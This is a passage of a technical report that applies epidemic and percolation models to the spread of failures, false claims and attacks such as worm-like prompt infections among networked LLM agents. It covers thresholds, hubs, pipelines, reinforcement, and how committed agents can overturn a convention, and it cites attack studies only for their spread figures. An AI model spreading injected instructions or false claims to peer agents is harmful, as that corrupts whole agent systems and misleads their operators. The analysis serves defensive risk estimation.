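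*Investigating the Trade-off between Infections and Social Interactions* (2024) notes that triples need a different estimate when they form triangles, where two contacts of an agent are also contacts of each other. Triangles are probably common among agents that share group chats. In *Insights from unifying modern approximations to infections on networks*, House and Keeling (2010) compared several approximations with 1,000 simulated SIR outbreaks on a network of about 10,000 nodes, with an average of six contacts per node and many triangles. The equations for equal degrees underestimated early growth, and equations that allowed for unequal degrees but ignored triangles overestimated it. A model that included both agreed well with the simulations. The errors can also depend on how infectious the failure is. In *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*, pair equations for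 equal degrees matched simulations well at the transmission rate estimated for the spread of obesity in a real social network, but less closely at higher rates.

The approximation is very good in some cases. According to *Exact and approximate moment closures for non-Markovian network epidemics* (2015), a version that follows each pair of individuals separately is exact for SIR on a network without loops, if the starting state is known. Kiss and Simon (2011) report in *Exact and approximate epidemic models on networks* that when all N individuals are linked to each other, the approximation's error for SIS shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Neither case is much like a team of agents with a few contacts each, shared channels and reinfection. House and Keeling recommend simulating the outbreak directly if the whole network is known. Pair equations are more useful when an operator knows only a few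 summary figures, such as the average number of contacts.

### How many agents a failure can reach in t steps

A limit on the number of contacts also limits how quickly a failure can travel, even if every transmission succeeds. Suppose it crosses at most one link per step. The first agent can infect k others in the first step. Each of those can infect k − 1 more in the second step, and so on. For k above two, the total after t steps is therefore at most

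1 + k((k − 1)^t − 1)/(k − 2)

For k = 4 this simplifies to 2 × 3^t − 1, which is about 354,000 after 11 steps and just over a million after 12. In a random network, the infection takes a few more steps to reach every agent, because its branches start to meet once much of the network is infected.

The bound describes the fastest arrangement, in which no two branches ever meet. On a square grid they meet constantly. After t steps the failure fills a diamond around the starting agent that contains 2t² + 2t + 1 agents, so it needs 707 steps to reach a million, even on a grid large enough that it never hits an edge. Every agent still has exactly four contacts:

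| How the four contacts are arranged | Most agents reached after t steps | Steps to reach a million |
|---|---|---|
| New contacts at every step | 5^t | 9 |
| Fixed, with branches that never meet | 2 × 3^t − 1 | 12 |
| Fixed, on a square grid | 2t² + 2t + 1 | 707 |
| Fixed, on a ring, two nearest agents on each side | 4t + 1 | 250,000 |

The first row assumes that infected agents never recover and meet four susceptible strangers at every step. In the worst case, replacing these contacts with fixed ones delays the spread by only three steps if the network is tree-like, but by hundreds or hundreds of thousands of steps if the contacts are local. Estimating how much time there is to react therefore requires knowing which agents are linked, as well as how many links each agent has.

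The bound holds whatever rule agents use to adopt the failure, since stricter rules can only slow its spread. But the limit on contacts must cover shared channels as well as private ones. If 1,200 agents all read one message board, a single post can expose them all in one step, however few private channels they have.

### Can five peers produce an R above 20?

*AgentWorm*, whose projection for 40,000 agents appeared in the previous section, combines five peers per cycle with an R of 21 to 32. If those five peers are fixed contacts in a random network, R can't exceed four, and even the agent that starts the outbreak can infect at most five others.

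Keeling and Grenfell offer a check on such figures: divide R by the probability of infecting a given contact to get the smallest neighbourhood that could produce that R. For measles, with an R of 11 to 15 and a probability of 0.75, this gives 15 to 20 people. An R of 21 would need at least 21 different susceptible peers, even if every transmission succeeded.

The objection holds only if each agent keeps the same peers. *AgentWorm* gives the number of peers as an average number of active connections per cycle, and its attack spreads to "newly encountered" peers, which fits changing contacts better. An agent that stays infectious for 20 cycles and meets five new peers in each would meet 100, enough for an R above 20. Fixed and changing contacts give the most different results at one peer per cycle, which *AgentWorm* calls the sparsest topology. With slow cleaning and the average success rate,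 the paper's formula has infections level off at about 90% of the platform. If each agent's single peer never changed, the platform would consist of 20,000 separate pairs, and a failure in one agent could reach only one other.

The projection uses SIS, so an agent can infect the same peer again after someone has cleaned it. These repeats add to the number of infections but not to the reach, which counts each agent once. The cap of four also counts each agent only once. Even with repeats, fixed peers couldn't produce an R of 21. While a peer is infected, it and the agent that infected it are about equally likely to recover first, so each agent causes at most about two infections per peer on average, or ten across five peers.

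With fixed peers in a random network, R depends on what happens when an infected agent tries the same peer repeatedly. If each cycle had an independent 40% chance of success (the rate against the most resistant model), an infected agent would eventually infect 93% of its peers under slow cleaning, and R would be about 3.7. If a peer that resisted once always resisted, R would be 4 × 0.40 = 1.6. The retry results in *AgentWorm* fall between these extremes. Attacks on GLM-5 succeeded on the first attempt in 48% of trials and within three attempts in 56%, compared with the 86% expected if attempts were independent. Some of this gap arises because the figures pool easy and hard attack routes, but repeated exposure seems to add less risk than a constant transmission rate implies.

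Even if the objection is right, much of the warning still holds. An R of 1.6 or 3.7 is still above one, so the infection could spread widely on a random network. If every cycle did bring a new 40% chance, the pair approximation would put the plateau above 95%, about the same as the published figure, because each cleaned agent would still have five peers that could reinfect it. If those five peers were instead the other members of a closed group chat, every agent would still have five contacts, but the failure could reach only six of the 40,000 agents.

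## What decides whether a failure stays small or reaches most agents?

An R above one means a failure can keep growing in a large system. It doesn't show how often a single infected agent starts a large outbreak, or how many agents the outbreak reaches. Both depend on how the links are arranged. For SIR failures, we can calculate both from the contact network without following the spread hour by hour.

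### Deciding every link in advance

In an SIR outbreak each agent is infectious only once, so the failure gets at most one chance to cross each link. This lets Newman replace the epidemic with a simpler problem, in which each link in the contact network is kept in advance with probability T, the transmissibility, and the rest are deleted. The failure will reach every agent still connected to the first infected agent, directly or through others. Physicists call this bond percolation, after liquid seeping through a porous material.

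According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), the correspondence is exact for the final state of the outbreak. It shows which agents end up infected, but not when.

Consider a large random network in which every agent has k contacts, and suppose a large outbreak has run its course. Let u be the probability that a given link did not bring the failure to a given agent. This can happen in two ways. Either the link was deleted, with probability 1 − T, or it was kept but the contact at the other end never caught the failure from any of its own k − 1 other links. The second case has probability Tu^(k−1), so

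u = 1 − T + Tu^(k−1)

An agent escapes if none of its k links brings the failure, which has probability u^k. The reach, as a share of all agents, is therefore

S = 1 − u^k

For k = 4 and T = 0.5, repeated substitution starting from u = 0.5 gives 0.56, then 0.59, then 0.60, and settles at 0.618. The reach is 1 − 0.618⁴, or 85%. β equals γ when T is 0.5, so under mixing R would be 4 and the reach would be 98%.

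The equation for u always has the solution u = 1, which means no large outbreak. It has a smaller solution only if T(k − 1) is above one, the same threshold that R gives. For k = 4, the threshold is T = 1/3. The reach rises steeply just above the threshold, from 18% at T = 0.35 to 54% at 0.40 and 74% at 0.45. In this range, a small error in estimating T causes a large error in the predicted reach.

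### How often an outbreak takes off

If each link is kept or deleted independently, the first agent belongs to the large connected cluster with probability S. The chance of a large outbreak then equals the share of agents it reaches, 85% in the example, and Newman states this as a general rule. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* shows that the rule holds only if every agent is infectious for the same length of time. When these times vary, an agent that recovers early probably infects nobody, and one that stays infectious for a long time infects most of its contacts.

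This variation leaves the reach unchanged on a random network. The links leading into an agent come from different contacts, whose infectious periods have nothing to do with one another. But it makes a failed start more likely, because all the links leading out of the first agent depend on the same infectious period. With k = 4 and T = 0.5:

| How transmission varies between agents | First agent infects nobody | Chance of a large outbreak | Reach of a large outbreak |
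|---|---|---|---|
| All agents are infectious for equally long | 6% | 85% | 85% |
| Agents recover at a constant rate | 20% | 66% | 85% |
| Half infect all their contacts, half infect none | 50% | 43% | 85% |

In the middle row, the first agent is equally likely to infect zero, one, two, three or four contacts, which gives the 20%. The bottom row shows the lowest chance possible for this T. It may be close to the truth for some agents, such as those that either notice a false claim and drop it or copy it into a summary that all their contacts read.

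*Second look* also tested the two methods in simulations where half the individuals were infectious for longer than the other half. Plain bond percolation consistently overestimated the chance of a large outbreak, while the corrected method came much closer. *Impact of the infectious period on epidemics* (2017) proves that making infectious periods more variable, while keeping their average the same, lowers the probability that the infection reaches any given group by any given time. This result holds for a wide class of models, including network and spatial ones. Variation has a similar effect when R is held fixed.

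A trial in which a planted failure dies out is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe. If the chance of a large outbreak is 43%, there is a 19% chance that the failure will die out in all of three independent trials, even though it could reach 85% of the agents in a fourth. A large outbreak is more likely when a failure starts in several places. In the middle row, five infected agents scattered across a large network would cause a large outbreak more than 99% of the time. Failures can start this way when agents run on the same model, because those agents can make the same mistake independently, as happened with the outdated versions of GitHub Actions.

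### A few agents with many contacts

So far we have assumed that every agent has the same number of contacts. In many systems a few agents, such as a coordinator that talks to every worker, have far more. These hubs are more likely to catch the failure because it can reach them through more links, and they can then pass it to more agents.

Let p_k be the share of agents with k contacts, and let angle brackets stand for averages over all agents. A randomly chosen link leads to an agent with k contacts with probability kp_k/⟨k⟩. That agent has k − 1 other links to pass the failure on. Averaging k − 1 over the agents that links lead to gives (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, so

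R = T(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩

Setting R to one gives the threshold:

T = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

When all agents have four contacts, the threshold is 4/(16 − 4), or 0.33. If instead 90% of agents have two contacts and 10% have 22, the average is still four, but ⟨k²⟩ rises from 16 to 52, and the threshold falls to 4/(52 − 4), or 0.083. The agents with 22 contacts are hubs, and 55% of link ends belong to them, so a failure that crosses a random link reaches a hub 55% of the time.

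The same method as before gives the reach. For the unequal network, u = 1 − T + T(0.45u + 0.55u²¹), because a link leads to an agent with one other link 45% of the time and to one with 21 other links 55% of the time. The table compares this network with the other two models at the same rates and average number of contacts.

| T | Random network, all agents have 4 contacts | Random network, 90% have 2 and 10% have 22 | Mixing, average of 4 contacts |
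|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | stays small | 7% | stays small |
| 0.29 (2/7) | stays small | 39% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 85% | 63% | 98% |

Hubs make it easier for an outbreak to grow but don't necessarily make it larger. At a T of 0.10, the failure can spread widely only on the network with hubs, where a mixing model based on the average number of contacts wrongly predicts that it will stay small. At 0.50, the same network has the lowest reach of the three. The failure infects nearly every hub, but most agents have only two links, and 42% of them escape.

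Newman checked the theory against simulations on networks of 100,000 nodes, running 10,000 outbreaks for each combination of settings. Most nodes had few contacts, and the number of contacts per node followed a power law that dropped off at around ten. The epidemic threshold was 0.329 according to the formula and about 0.32 in the simulations. It was 0.558 according to a mixing model in which each infected individual transmitted to the same average number of others.

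The formula assumes that a hub infects each of its contacts as easily as any other agent does. Newman works out a case in which the chance of infecting each contact is inversely proportional to the number of contacts, which may better fit agents that handle one conversation at a time. In that case, no large outbreak is possible, however unevenly contacts are distributed, because even a hub infects no more than one other agent on average.

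### Can the threshold disappear?

The threshold falls as ⟨k²⟩ rises. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k contacts falls off as a power of k, slowly enough that larger and larger hubs appear as the network grows. If the exponent is three or less, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit and the threshold tends to zero.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, found this effect while trying to explain computer viruses. They analysed reports of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. The strains that survived their first two months typically lasted another 6 to 14 months, though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Yet each strain infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In a network where all nodes have nearly equal degrees, an SIS infection persists at such a low level only if its rates are just above the threshold, which is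 unlikely to be true of every virus.

They then simulated SIS on scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million nodes, with six contacts per node on average, and found no threshold. When λ, the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate, was small, the infected share levelled off at about 2e^(−1/(3λ)), which is about 7% at λ = 0.1 and 0.3% at λ = 0.05. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks with the same average but nearly the same number of contacts for every node, and found a threshold of 0.164, close to the predicted one in six. A scale-free network could therefore explain why viruses persist at low levels without fine tuning of λ. The evidence is indirect because they had no map of who exchanged files with whom and assumed that these exchanges formed a network like the Internet's.

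The threshold is exactly zero only in an infinite network, and it can fall slowly as the network grows. A later formula in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) gives a threshold of about 0.07 for a network of the simulated kind with 10,000 nodes, and 0.05 for one with a million.

A cap on degree limits how far the threshold can fall. If no agent has more than K contacts, R can't exceed T(K − 1), so the threshold for T is at least 1/(K − 1) however large the system grows. With a cap of 22, the threshold can't fall below about 0.048. A high cap may not help much, however. In the 2002 study, scale-free networks with a power of about 2.5 and cut-offs between about 100 and 1,000 contacts had thresholds near a tenth of the value for networks with equal degrees.

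### Local links and long links

The threshold also depends on where the links go. The review *Spatial Networks* (2010) gives a bond percolation threshold of one half for a square grid, compared with one third for a random network of the same degree. At a T of 0.45, a failure would reach 74% of agents on the random network but a negligible share of those on a large grid.

The threshold of one half holds if all agents are infectious for the same length of time. If they instead recover at a constant rate, their infectious periods vary, and the simulated grid threshold of β/γ ≈ 1.17 corresponds to a T of about 0.54. Variable infectious periods therefore raise the threshold on a grid but leave it unchanged on a random network.

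Small teams have a similar effect. Suppose each agent belongs to two teams of three and the teams are otherwise formed at random, so each agent still has four contacts. An infected agent can infect a given teammate directly, with probability T, or, if the direct link fails, through the third member, with probability T²(1 − T). In each new team the failure enters, the first infected agent therefore infects 2(T + T² − T³) teammates on average, each of whom can carry the failure into one other team. This average reaches one when T is about 0.40, compared with 0.33 without teams.

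A few long links can remove much of this protection. In *Percolation and epidemics in a two-dimensional small world*, Newman, Jensen and Ziff (2001) studied a square grid with extra links between randomly chosen pairs of sites. They had in mind plant diseases, which spread mostly between neighbouring plants but occasionally travel further by wind or insect. Below the grid threshold, a failure fills a local cluster and stops unless a long link carries it to a distant part of the grid, where it can fill another cluster.

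They found that large outbreaks become possible when there is, on average, one end of a kept long link per local cluster. At a T of 0.40, an agent's local cluster contains about 32 agents on average, so very few long links are enough. Their formulas give roughly these values for a grid of 1,000 agents with 2,000 local links:

| Long links added | Threshold for T |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.45 |
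| 40 | 0.40 |
| 240 | 0.30 |

The predictions agreed closely with simulations on grids of about a million sites. Adding 40 long links to 2,000 links raises the average number of contacts by only 2%. That would hardly change a mixing model, but here it lowers the threshold by a fifth. The first few long links have the most effect because, according to the review *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007), the shift in the threshold is proportional to a power of their density when that density is low. For this grid the power is about 0.42, so removing four fifths of the long links only halves the shift. An operator who groups agents into local neighbourhoods would have to find nearly all the links between distant groups to keep most of the benefit.

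### When agents can catch the failure again

Percolation doesn't work for SIS because a failure can cross the same link many times. For any given network, a different calculation gives a condition under which the failure is sure to die out quickly.

Write the contact network as a matrix A, with a row and a column for each agent and a 1 wherever two agents are linked. List each agent's probability of being infected in a column of numbers, p. Multiplying p by βA gives the rate at which each agent receives infectious contacts. Some of those agents are already infected, but if the calculation ignores this, it overestimates the spread and becomes linear:

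dp/dt = (βA − γ)p

Repeatedly multiplying the column by A eventually stretches it by the same factor each time. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of A, called its spectral radius and written λ₁. In the long run, the overestimate grows at the rate βλ₁ − γ. If β/γ is below 1/λ₁, this rate is negative, so the overestimate shrinks and the actual infection must shrink too.

Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (2005), turned this into a limit on how long an infection can last. Below the threshold, the average time until it dies out is at most

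(ln N + 1)/(1 − βλ₁/γ)

average infectious periods, however many of the N agents were infected at the start. If 100 agents can all meet one another and R is 0.8, the limit is 28 infectious periods, or about 12 days if each lasts ten hours.

An infection in a finite system always dies out eventually, because at some point all infected agents happen to recover before infecting anyone else. Above the threshold, this can take an extremely long time. With the same 100 agents and an R of 1.6, an established infection lasts more than 10,000 infectious periods on average, which is over 11 years.

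Ganesh and colleagues also prove a condition for such long persistence. It depends on the smallest number of links to outsiders per member in any group of agents up to a certain size. If β/γ is above one divided by that number, the infection's average lifetime grows exponentially with a power of N. The condition rules out groups nearly cut off from the rest, in which an infection could become trapped and die out.

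The spectral radius is at least the average degree and at most the largest degree. If all agents have four contacts, it is exactly four, so a failure dies out quickly whenever β/γ is below 0.25. On the network where 90% of agents have two contacts and 10% have 22, it is about 13, so a failure is guaranteed to die out quickly only if β/γ is below about 0.08. Using the average degree of four instead would put this limit about three times as high, which can give false reassurance.

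A failure can die out even when the condition isn't met. A large square grid also has a spectral radius of four, so the condition only guarantees die-out below 0.25, but the grid's SIS threshold is about 0.41, so the failure also dies out between 0.25 and 0.41.

A single hub can keep an infection going. Suppose a coordinator is linked to 100 workers that have no links to one another. Each agent has about two contacts on average, but the spectral radius is √100, or 10. If β/γ is 0.1, an infected coordinator infects up to ten workers before it recovers, and each has about a one in ten chance of reinfecting it. The coordinator is therefore reinfected about once per round, just enough to replace the original infection. Ganesh and colleagues analyzed such star networks separately because their two general conditions leave a wide range of β/γ unresolved for them. They found that persistence starts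 at a β/γ only slightly above the order of 1/√N.

The argument applies to any hub, because a hub and its contacts contain a star. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) concludes that the SIS threshold tends to zero in large networks unless there is a strict upper limit on degree. This holds even on scale-free networks with a power above three, where the degree formula gives a positive threshold for SIR. The results differ because workers can't reinfect a recovered coordinator in SIR. A limit on degree therefore matters even more when hubs can be reinfected after an operator cleans them than it does for one-off mistakes.

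The spectral condition is also useful for SIR, where it limits how many agents are ever infected when only a few are infected at the start (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie, 2006, *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*).

### One-way pipelines

All the networks above have two-way links. *The structure and function of complex networks* (2003) points out that computer viruses, unlike most human diseases, normally spread over one-way links. Agents that hand work down a pipeline also pass things mainly one way.

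In a chain of 11 agents where each passes its output only to the next, all the ones in the matrix lie on the same side of the diagonal. Its spectral radius is therefore zero, so the spectral condition holds for every transmission rate. A failure does die out, as predicted, because the last agent has no one to pass it to. But if the failure starts at the first agent and each agent passes it on with probability 0.9, it has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of reaching the last agent, and it still infects 6.9 of the 11 agents on average.

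Failures can survive much longer in pipelines with several agents at each stage. Suppose one agent feeds a stage of three, and each agent in every later stage reads the outputs of all three agents in the stage before. If each transmission succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the failure survives ten stages about 99.9% of the time, even though the spectral radius is still zero. A failure can also grow quickly before it reaches the end. Suppose one agent instructs three, each of those instructs another three, and so on for three levels, making 40 agents in all. With the same transmission probability, each level has on average 2.7 times as many infected agents as the level above, and the failure infects about 31 of the 40.

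*Second look* explains why the threshold misses this. On a one-way network, the threshold marks the point at which a large group of agents appears whose members can all infect one another, directly or through others. A failure's reach is every agent downstream of where it starts, whether or not that agent belongs to such a group. A pure pipeline has no such group, because no agent can infect one further upstream.

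The team of seven that built the data-analysis tool is almost a pure pipeline. The planner passes the false pandas version to three agents, and two of those pass it to three more. With a T of 0.9, the claim infects 1 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.81 agents, or 6.1 of the seven on average. The only loop is between the coder and the reviewer, who can write back. This loop raises the spectral radius from zero to one, but it doesn't spread the claim to any more agents, because the reviewer can get the claim only from the coder. It can, however, bring the mistake back after the coder has corrected it.

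A threshold therefore shows whether a failure can keep growing or circulating, but it shows whether the failure will stay small only in a large system. In the earlier example, where R was 0.86, the average outbreak was nine agents, which is negligible in a large network but more than the whole team of seven.

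## What if an agent needs several exposures before it adopts?

In the models so far, each exposure has its own chance of infecting an agent, regardless of earlier exposures. This is called simple contagion. If every exposure succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance that an agent has adopted is 30% after one exposure, 51% after two and 66% after three, so each exposure adds less than the one before.

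An agent that weighs its colleagues' opinions may ignore one colleague who says that the latest pandas is version 2, but accept the claim when three say so. This is called complex contagion. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) reports that gossip and job advice spread among people by simple contagion, while behaviour with substantial costs or risks may need reinforcement. Adding links to a network can stop a complex contagion, even though it can only help a simple one spread.

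### Why more links can stop a cascade

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied networks in which each agent adopts once a set share of its contacts has adopted. This share is the agent's adoption threshold, φ. It applies to a single agent, whereas the outbreak threshold in the earlier sections applies to a whole system.

Suppose φ is 0.3. An agent with three contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, because 1/3 is above 0.3, but an agent with four contacts needs two adopters, because 1/4 is below 0.3. If every agent in a connected random network has three contacts, a failure that starts in one agent therefore spreads from contact to contact until it reaches everyone. If every agent has four contacts, the failure never spreads beyond the first agent.

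Watts's term for an agent that needs only one adopting contact is "vulnerable". As *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains, this means that φ is above zero and at most 1/k. All other agents with a positive threshold are "stable". A cascade that starts from one agent in a large random network can grow only through vulnerable agents. Let v_k be the share of agents with k contacts that are vulnerable. The reproduction number then has the same form as for hubs under simple contagion, except that transmissibility is one for vulnerable agents and zero for stable ones:

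R = Σ k(k − 1)v_k p_k/⟨k⟩

A single agent can start a large cascade if this sum is above one. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives the borderline case, where the sum equals one.

The table applies the condition to large networks whose links join random pairs of agents, so the number of contacts per agent varies around the average.

| Adoption threshold (φ) | Most contacts a vulnerable agent can have | Average number of contacts at which one agent can start a large cascade |
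|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 to 13.7 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 to 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| 0.30 | 3 | none |

Whitney, in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, explains that the network is split into small, disconnected pieces below the lower limit, while above the upper limit agents resist because so many of their contacts are stable. Simple contagion has only the lower limit. At φ = 0.30 the sum never exceeds 0.84 on this kind of network, so one agent cannot start a large cascade, whatever the average number of contacts.

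The condition covers only cascades that start from a single agent. With enough starting agents, a large cascade happens whatever the adoption threshold, as *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes. Take the random network where every agent has four contacts and φ is 0.3, and let a share ρ of agents start out infected. Let q be the probability that a given contact becomes infected without help from the agent itself. The contact either starts infected or has at least two infected agents among its three other contacts, so

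q = ρ + (1 − ρ)(3q² − 2q³)

If 10% of agents start infected, the failure stops at 22% of the network, but if 12% do, it reaches every agent. The threshold is a starting share of one in nine, or about 11%. Agents that run the same model and independently make the same mistake could make up that share.

Extra contacts protect an agent only if it reacts to the share of its contacts that have adopted. *Mitigation of cascading failures in complex networks* points out that under such a rule, an agent with many contacts needs more of them to adopt before it does. If the agent instead reacts to a fixed number of adopters, such as two, each extra contact makes that number easier to reach.

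### Why clusters help and single long links fail

In *Complex contagions and the weakness of long ties* (2007), Centola and Macy used a rule based on the number of exposures. They argued that long links, which speed up simple contagion, can be useless for complex contagion. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) explains that a long link delivers only one exposure, fewer than the agent needs.

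Suppose 1,000 agents form a ring, each linked to its two nearest agents on either side, and an agent adopts once two of its contacts have. If two neighbouring agents start infected, the next agent on each side is linked to both, so it adopts. The agent after that then has two infected contacts and adopts too. The failure spreads this way in both directions and reaches all 1,000 agents after 499 steps. On a large random network with the same four contacts per agent, two linked agents almost never share a contact, so the failure nearly always stops at the original two.

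A single long link from the infected part of the ring doesn't infect a distant agent, because that agent hears from only one adopter. Two links to the same agent would infect it, but its neighbours would still have only one infected contact each. The failure can spread there only after a third long link reaches one of those neighbours. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) describes such routes as chains of bridges wide enough to provide reinforcement at every step.

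Clustering helps spread only some of the behaviours that respond to reinforcement. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) cites recent work by Wan, Riedl and Lazer, which found that clustered networks have the advantage only if agents rarely adopt without reinforcement and nearly always adopt with it. If one exposure is often enough, long links can matter more because they reach new agents.

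### Do language models wait for reinforcement?

Banerjee and Moghaddas told a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, that some number of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. The probability followed an S-shaped curve. The first few endorsements had little effect, but a few more made acceptance likely. Under simple contagion, the first endorsement would have had the largest effect.

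A plausible claim needed three expert peers for a 50% chance of adoption, but more than nine unreliable ones. With a second model, Mistral-7B, the number of peers needed for the same chance rose from 2.1 for a plausible temperature to 9.9 for an implausible one. The persona in the prompt had an even stronger effect. Qwen accepted both plausible and implausible claims from a single peer when the prompt described a credulous agent, and never accepted either when it described a hardened sceptic. The same model can therefore produce simple contagion, complex contagion or no contagion, depending on its instructions.

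The S-shape may also come partly from the wording of the standard persona, which described the agent as tending to accept a claim if "enough trusted peers" accept it. This comes close to instructing the model to follow a threshold rule, so the curves are weaker evidence of how models behave without such an instruction.

Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on networks and chose claims that could either spread or fail. With Qwen, the belief reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones with the same average number of contacts. With Mistral, it reached 83% and 65%. These results agree with Centola and Macy's argument, though the networks were very small. When the researchers added permanent believers until everyone agreed and then removed those believers, the other agents kept the belief. In a complex contagion, infected agents can reinforce one another, so removing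 the original source may not end it.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* tested whether agents react to the fraction or the number of contacts that have adopted. The researchers told a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model how many of the accounts it followed supported a political post, and asked whether it would share the post. The agents followed neither rule exactly. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the rate was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts needed six or seven sharers before it was more likely than not to share, and one with 152 needed roughly 12 to 18. As the number of contacts grew, the required number of sharers rose while the required fraction fell.

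The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared a post, the agent passed it on 82% of the time when it supported gun ownership, but at most 23% of the time for each of the other three posts. On a random network with an average of two contacts per agent, Watts's sum was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. All four values are below one, so none of the posts could spread widely from a vanishingly small fraction of agents, but the gun post came close. In simulations that queried the model for every decision, the gun post reached half the network when about 3% of agents started with it. When agents had five contacts on average, about 6% had to start with it. The extra links made the gun post harder to spread, as Watts's model predicts, but helped the other three posts, which depended more on reinforcement.

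In Durupinar's crowd simulation, alarm spread without any sign of a critical mass. To test for one, Durupinar changed the infection term of the SIS model from βi(1 − i) to βi^h(1 − i). If h is above one, transmission speeds up disproportionately as more agents become alarmed. The best fit had an h close to one and was no better than the ordinary SIS model. This is only weak evidence for simple contagion, because Durupinar fitted the average of 20 runs, and averaging can smooth out sudden jumps that happen at different times in different runs. Also, the agents were reacting to their surroundings as well as to one another.

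Attacks provide better evidence that one contact can be enough. The manipulated image in *Agent Smith* could infect an agent in a single chat, and in *AgentWorm* repeated attempts raised the chance of infection less than independent attempts would have. An instruction that takes effect once an agent loads it doesn't need support from several other agents, though a claim that an agent judges by its peers' views may. The pandas claim could spread either way, because the coder may just trust the planner, while a reviewer who sees several drafts may count how many agree. The two studies that measured reinforcement directly both used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much reinforcement matters for the most capable current models.

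### A naming game on four kinds of network

Agents also influence one another when they settle on a shared convention, such as a name for a file or a format for a report. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the naming game. In an interaction, two linked agents each choose one of two words, such as "she" and "he", and succeed if they match. Each agent remembers what it said and heard in its last five interactions. It gains from matching its partner but has no incentive to make the whole population agree.

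Querying a language model for every choice would have been too expensive. Passaro and colleagues instead used policies that earlier research had extracted from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, all of them now well behind the frontier. An agent can have 1,365 different memories in this game, and a policy gives the probability of choosing each word for each memory. This made it possible to simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with 11 pairs of words. The populations played on four networks, described here for 10,000 agents:

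- a fully connected network, equivalent to mixing;
- an unequal network with hubs of up to 100 contacts and an average of 8.6;
- a nearly equal network with an average of 4.8 contacts;
- a random network where every agent had exactly four contacts.

QwQ, GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents reached consensus fastest on the fully connected network and slowest on the one with four contacts each. QwQ slowed the most, taking from 1.3 times as long for one word pair to 12.2 times as long for "she" and "he". Raising the number of contacts to 16 per agent removed most of this slowdown, and no QwQ pair then took more than 1.8 times as long as on the fully connected network. Llama didn't follow this pattern, and for three of its word pairs the order of the networks was reversed.

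The network rarely changed which word won. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus on every network, and in 40 of them the same word won most runs on each network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents, "she" won every run under mixing, but "he" won 95% of runs on the network where each agent had four contacts. "Tall" won at least 99.5% of runs under mixing, but "short" won at least 94.5% on the four-contact network. Both reversals became stronger in larger populations, so chance in small groups can't explain them.

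Sparse networks also let agents agree in some cases where full mixing prevented it. For the words "young" and "old", fully connected populations of Llama agents never reached consensus at the sizes tested, but they always did on the nearly equal network and on the one with four contacts per agent. Passaro and colleagues then reshuffled all links before every interaction, so that agents kept the same number of contacts but no longer met the same partners. Consensus disappeared completely, which shows that it depended on lasting contacts. Sparse networks did little for "more" and "less", the other pair that failed under full mixing. With four contacts per agent, only 10% of runs reached consensus among 1,000 agents, and none did in larger populations.

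### How many committed agents can overturn a convention?

Passaro and colleagues also started populations of 10,000 agents in full agreement and replaced some with committed agents, which always used the other word. They looked for the smallest committed share that converted the population in at least half of the runs. On the unequal network, the median was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. On the nearly equal network, the medians for the same three placements were closer together, at 6%, 13% and 15%.

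The committed agents' share of all link ends explains most of these differences, because agents with more contacts take part in more interactions. On the unequal network, the best-connected 2.6% of agents (the unrounded median) hold about 16% of all link ends, the same as a random 16% of agents. The 35% with the fewest contacts hold about 17%. On the nearly equal network, the share is about 13% for all three placements. Fewer committed agents therefore seem to be needed at hubs mainly because hubs take part in so many interactions. However, the medians pool all four models, and individual cases varied widely. For some Llama conventions, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough, while in seven cases the convention changed only if every agent was committed.

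The next table shows the median committed share needed when positions were random. The preferred word is the one that usually wins under mixing.

| Model | Word to overturn | Four contacts each | Nearly equal | Unequal | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | preferred | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | other | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | preferred | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
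| Phi-4 | other | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | preferred | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | other | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | preferred | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | other | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

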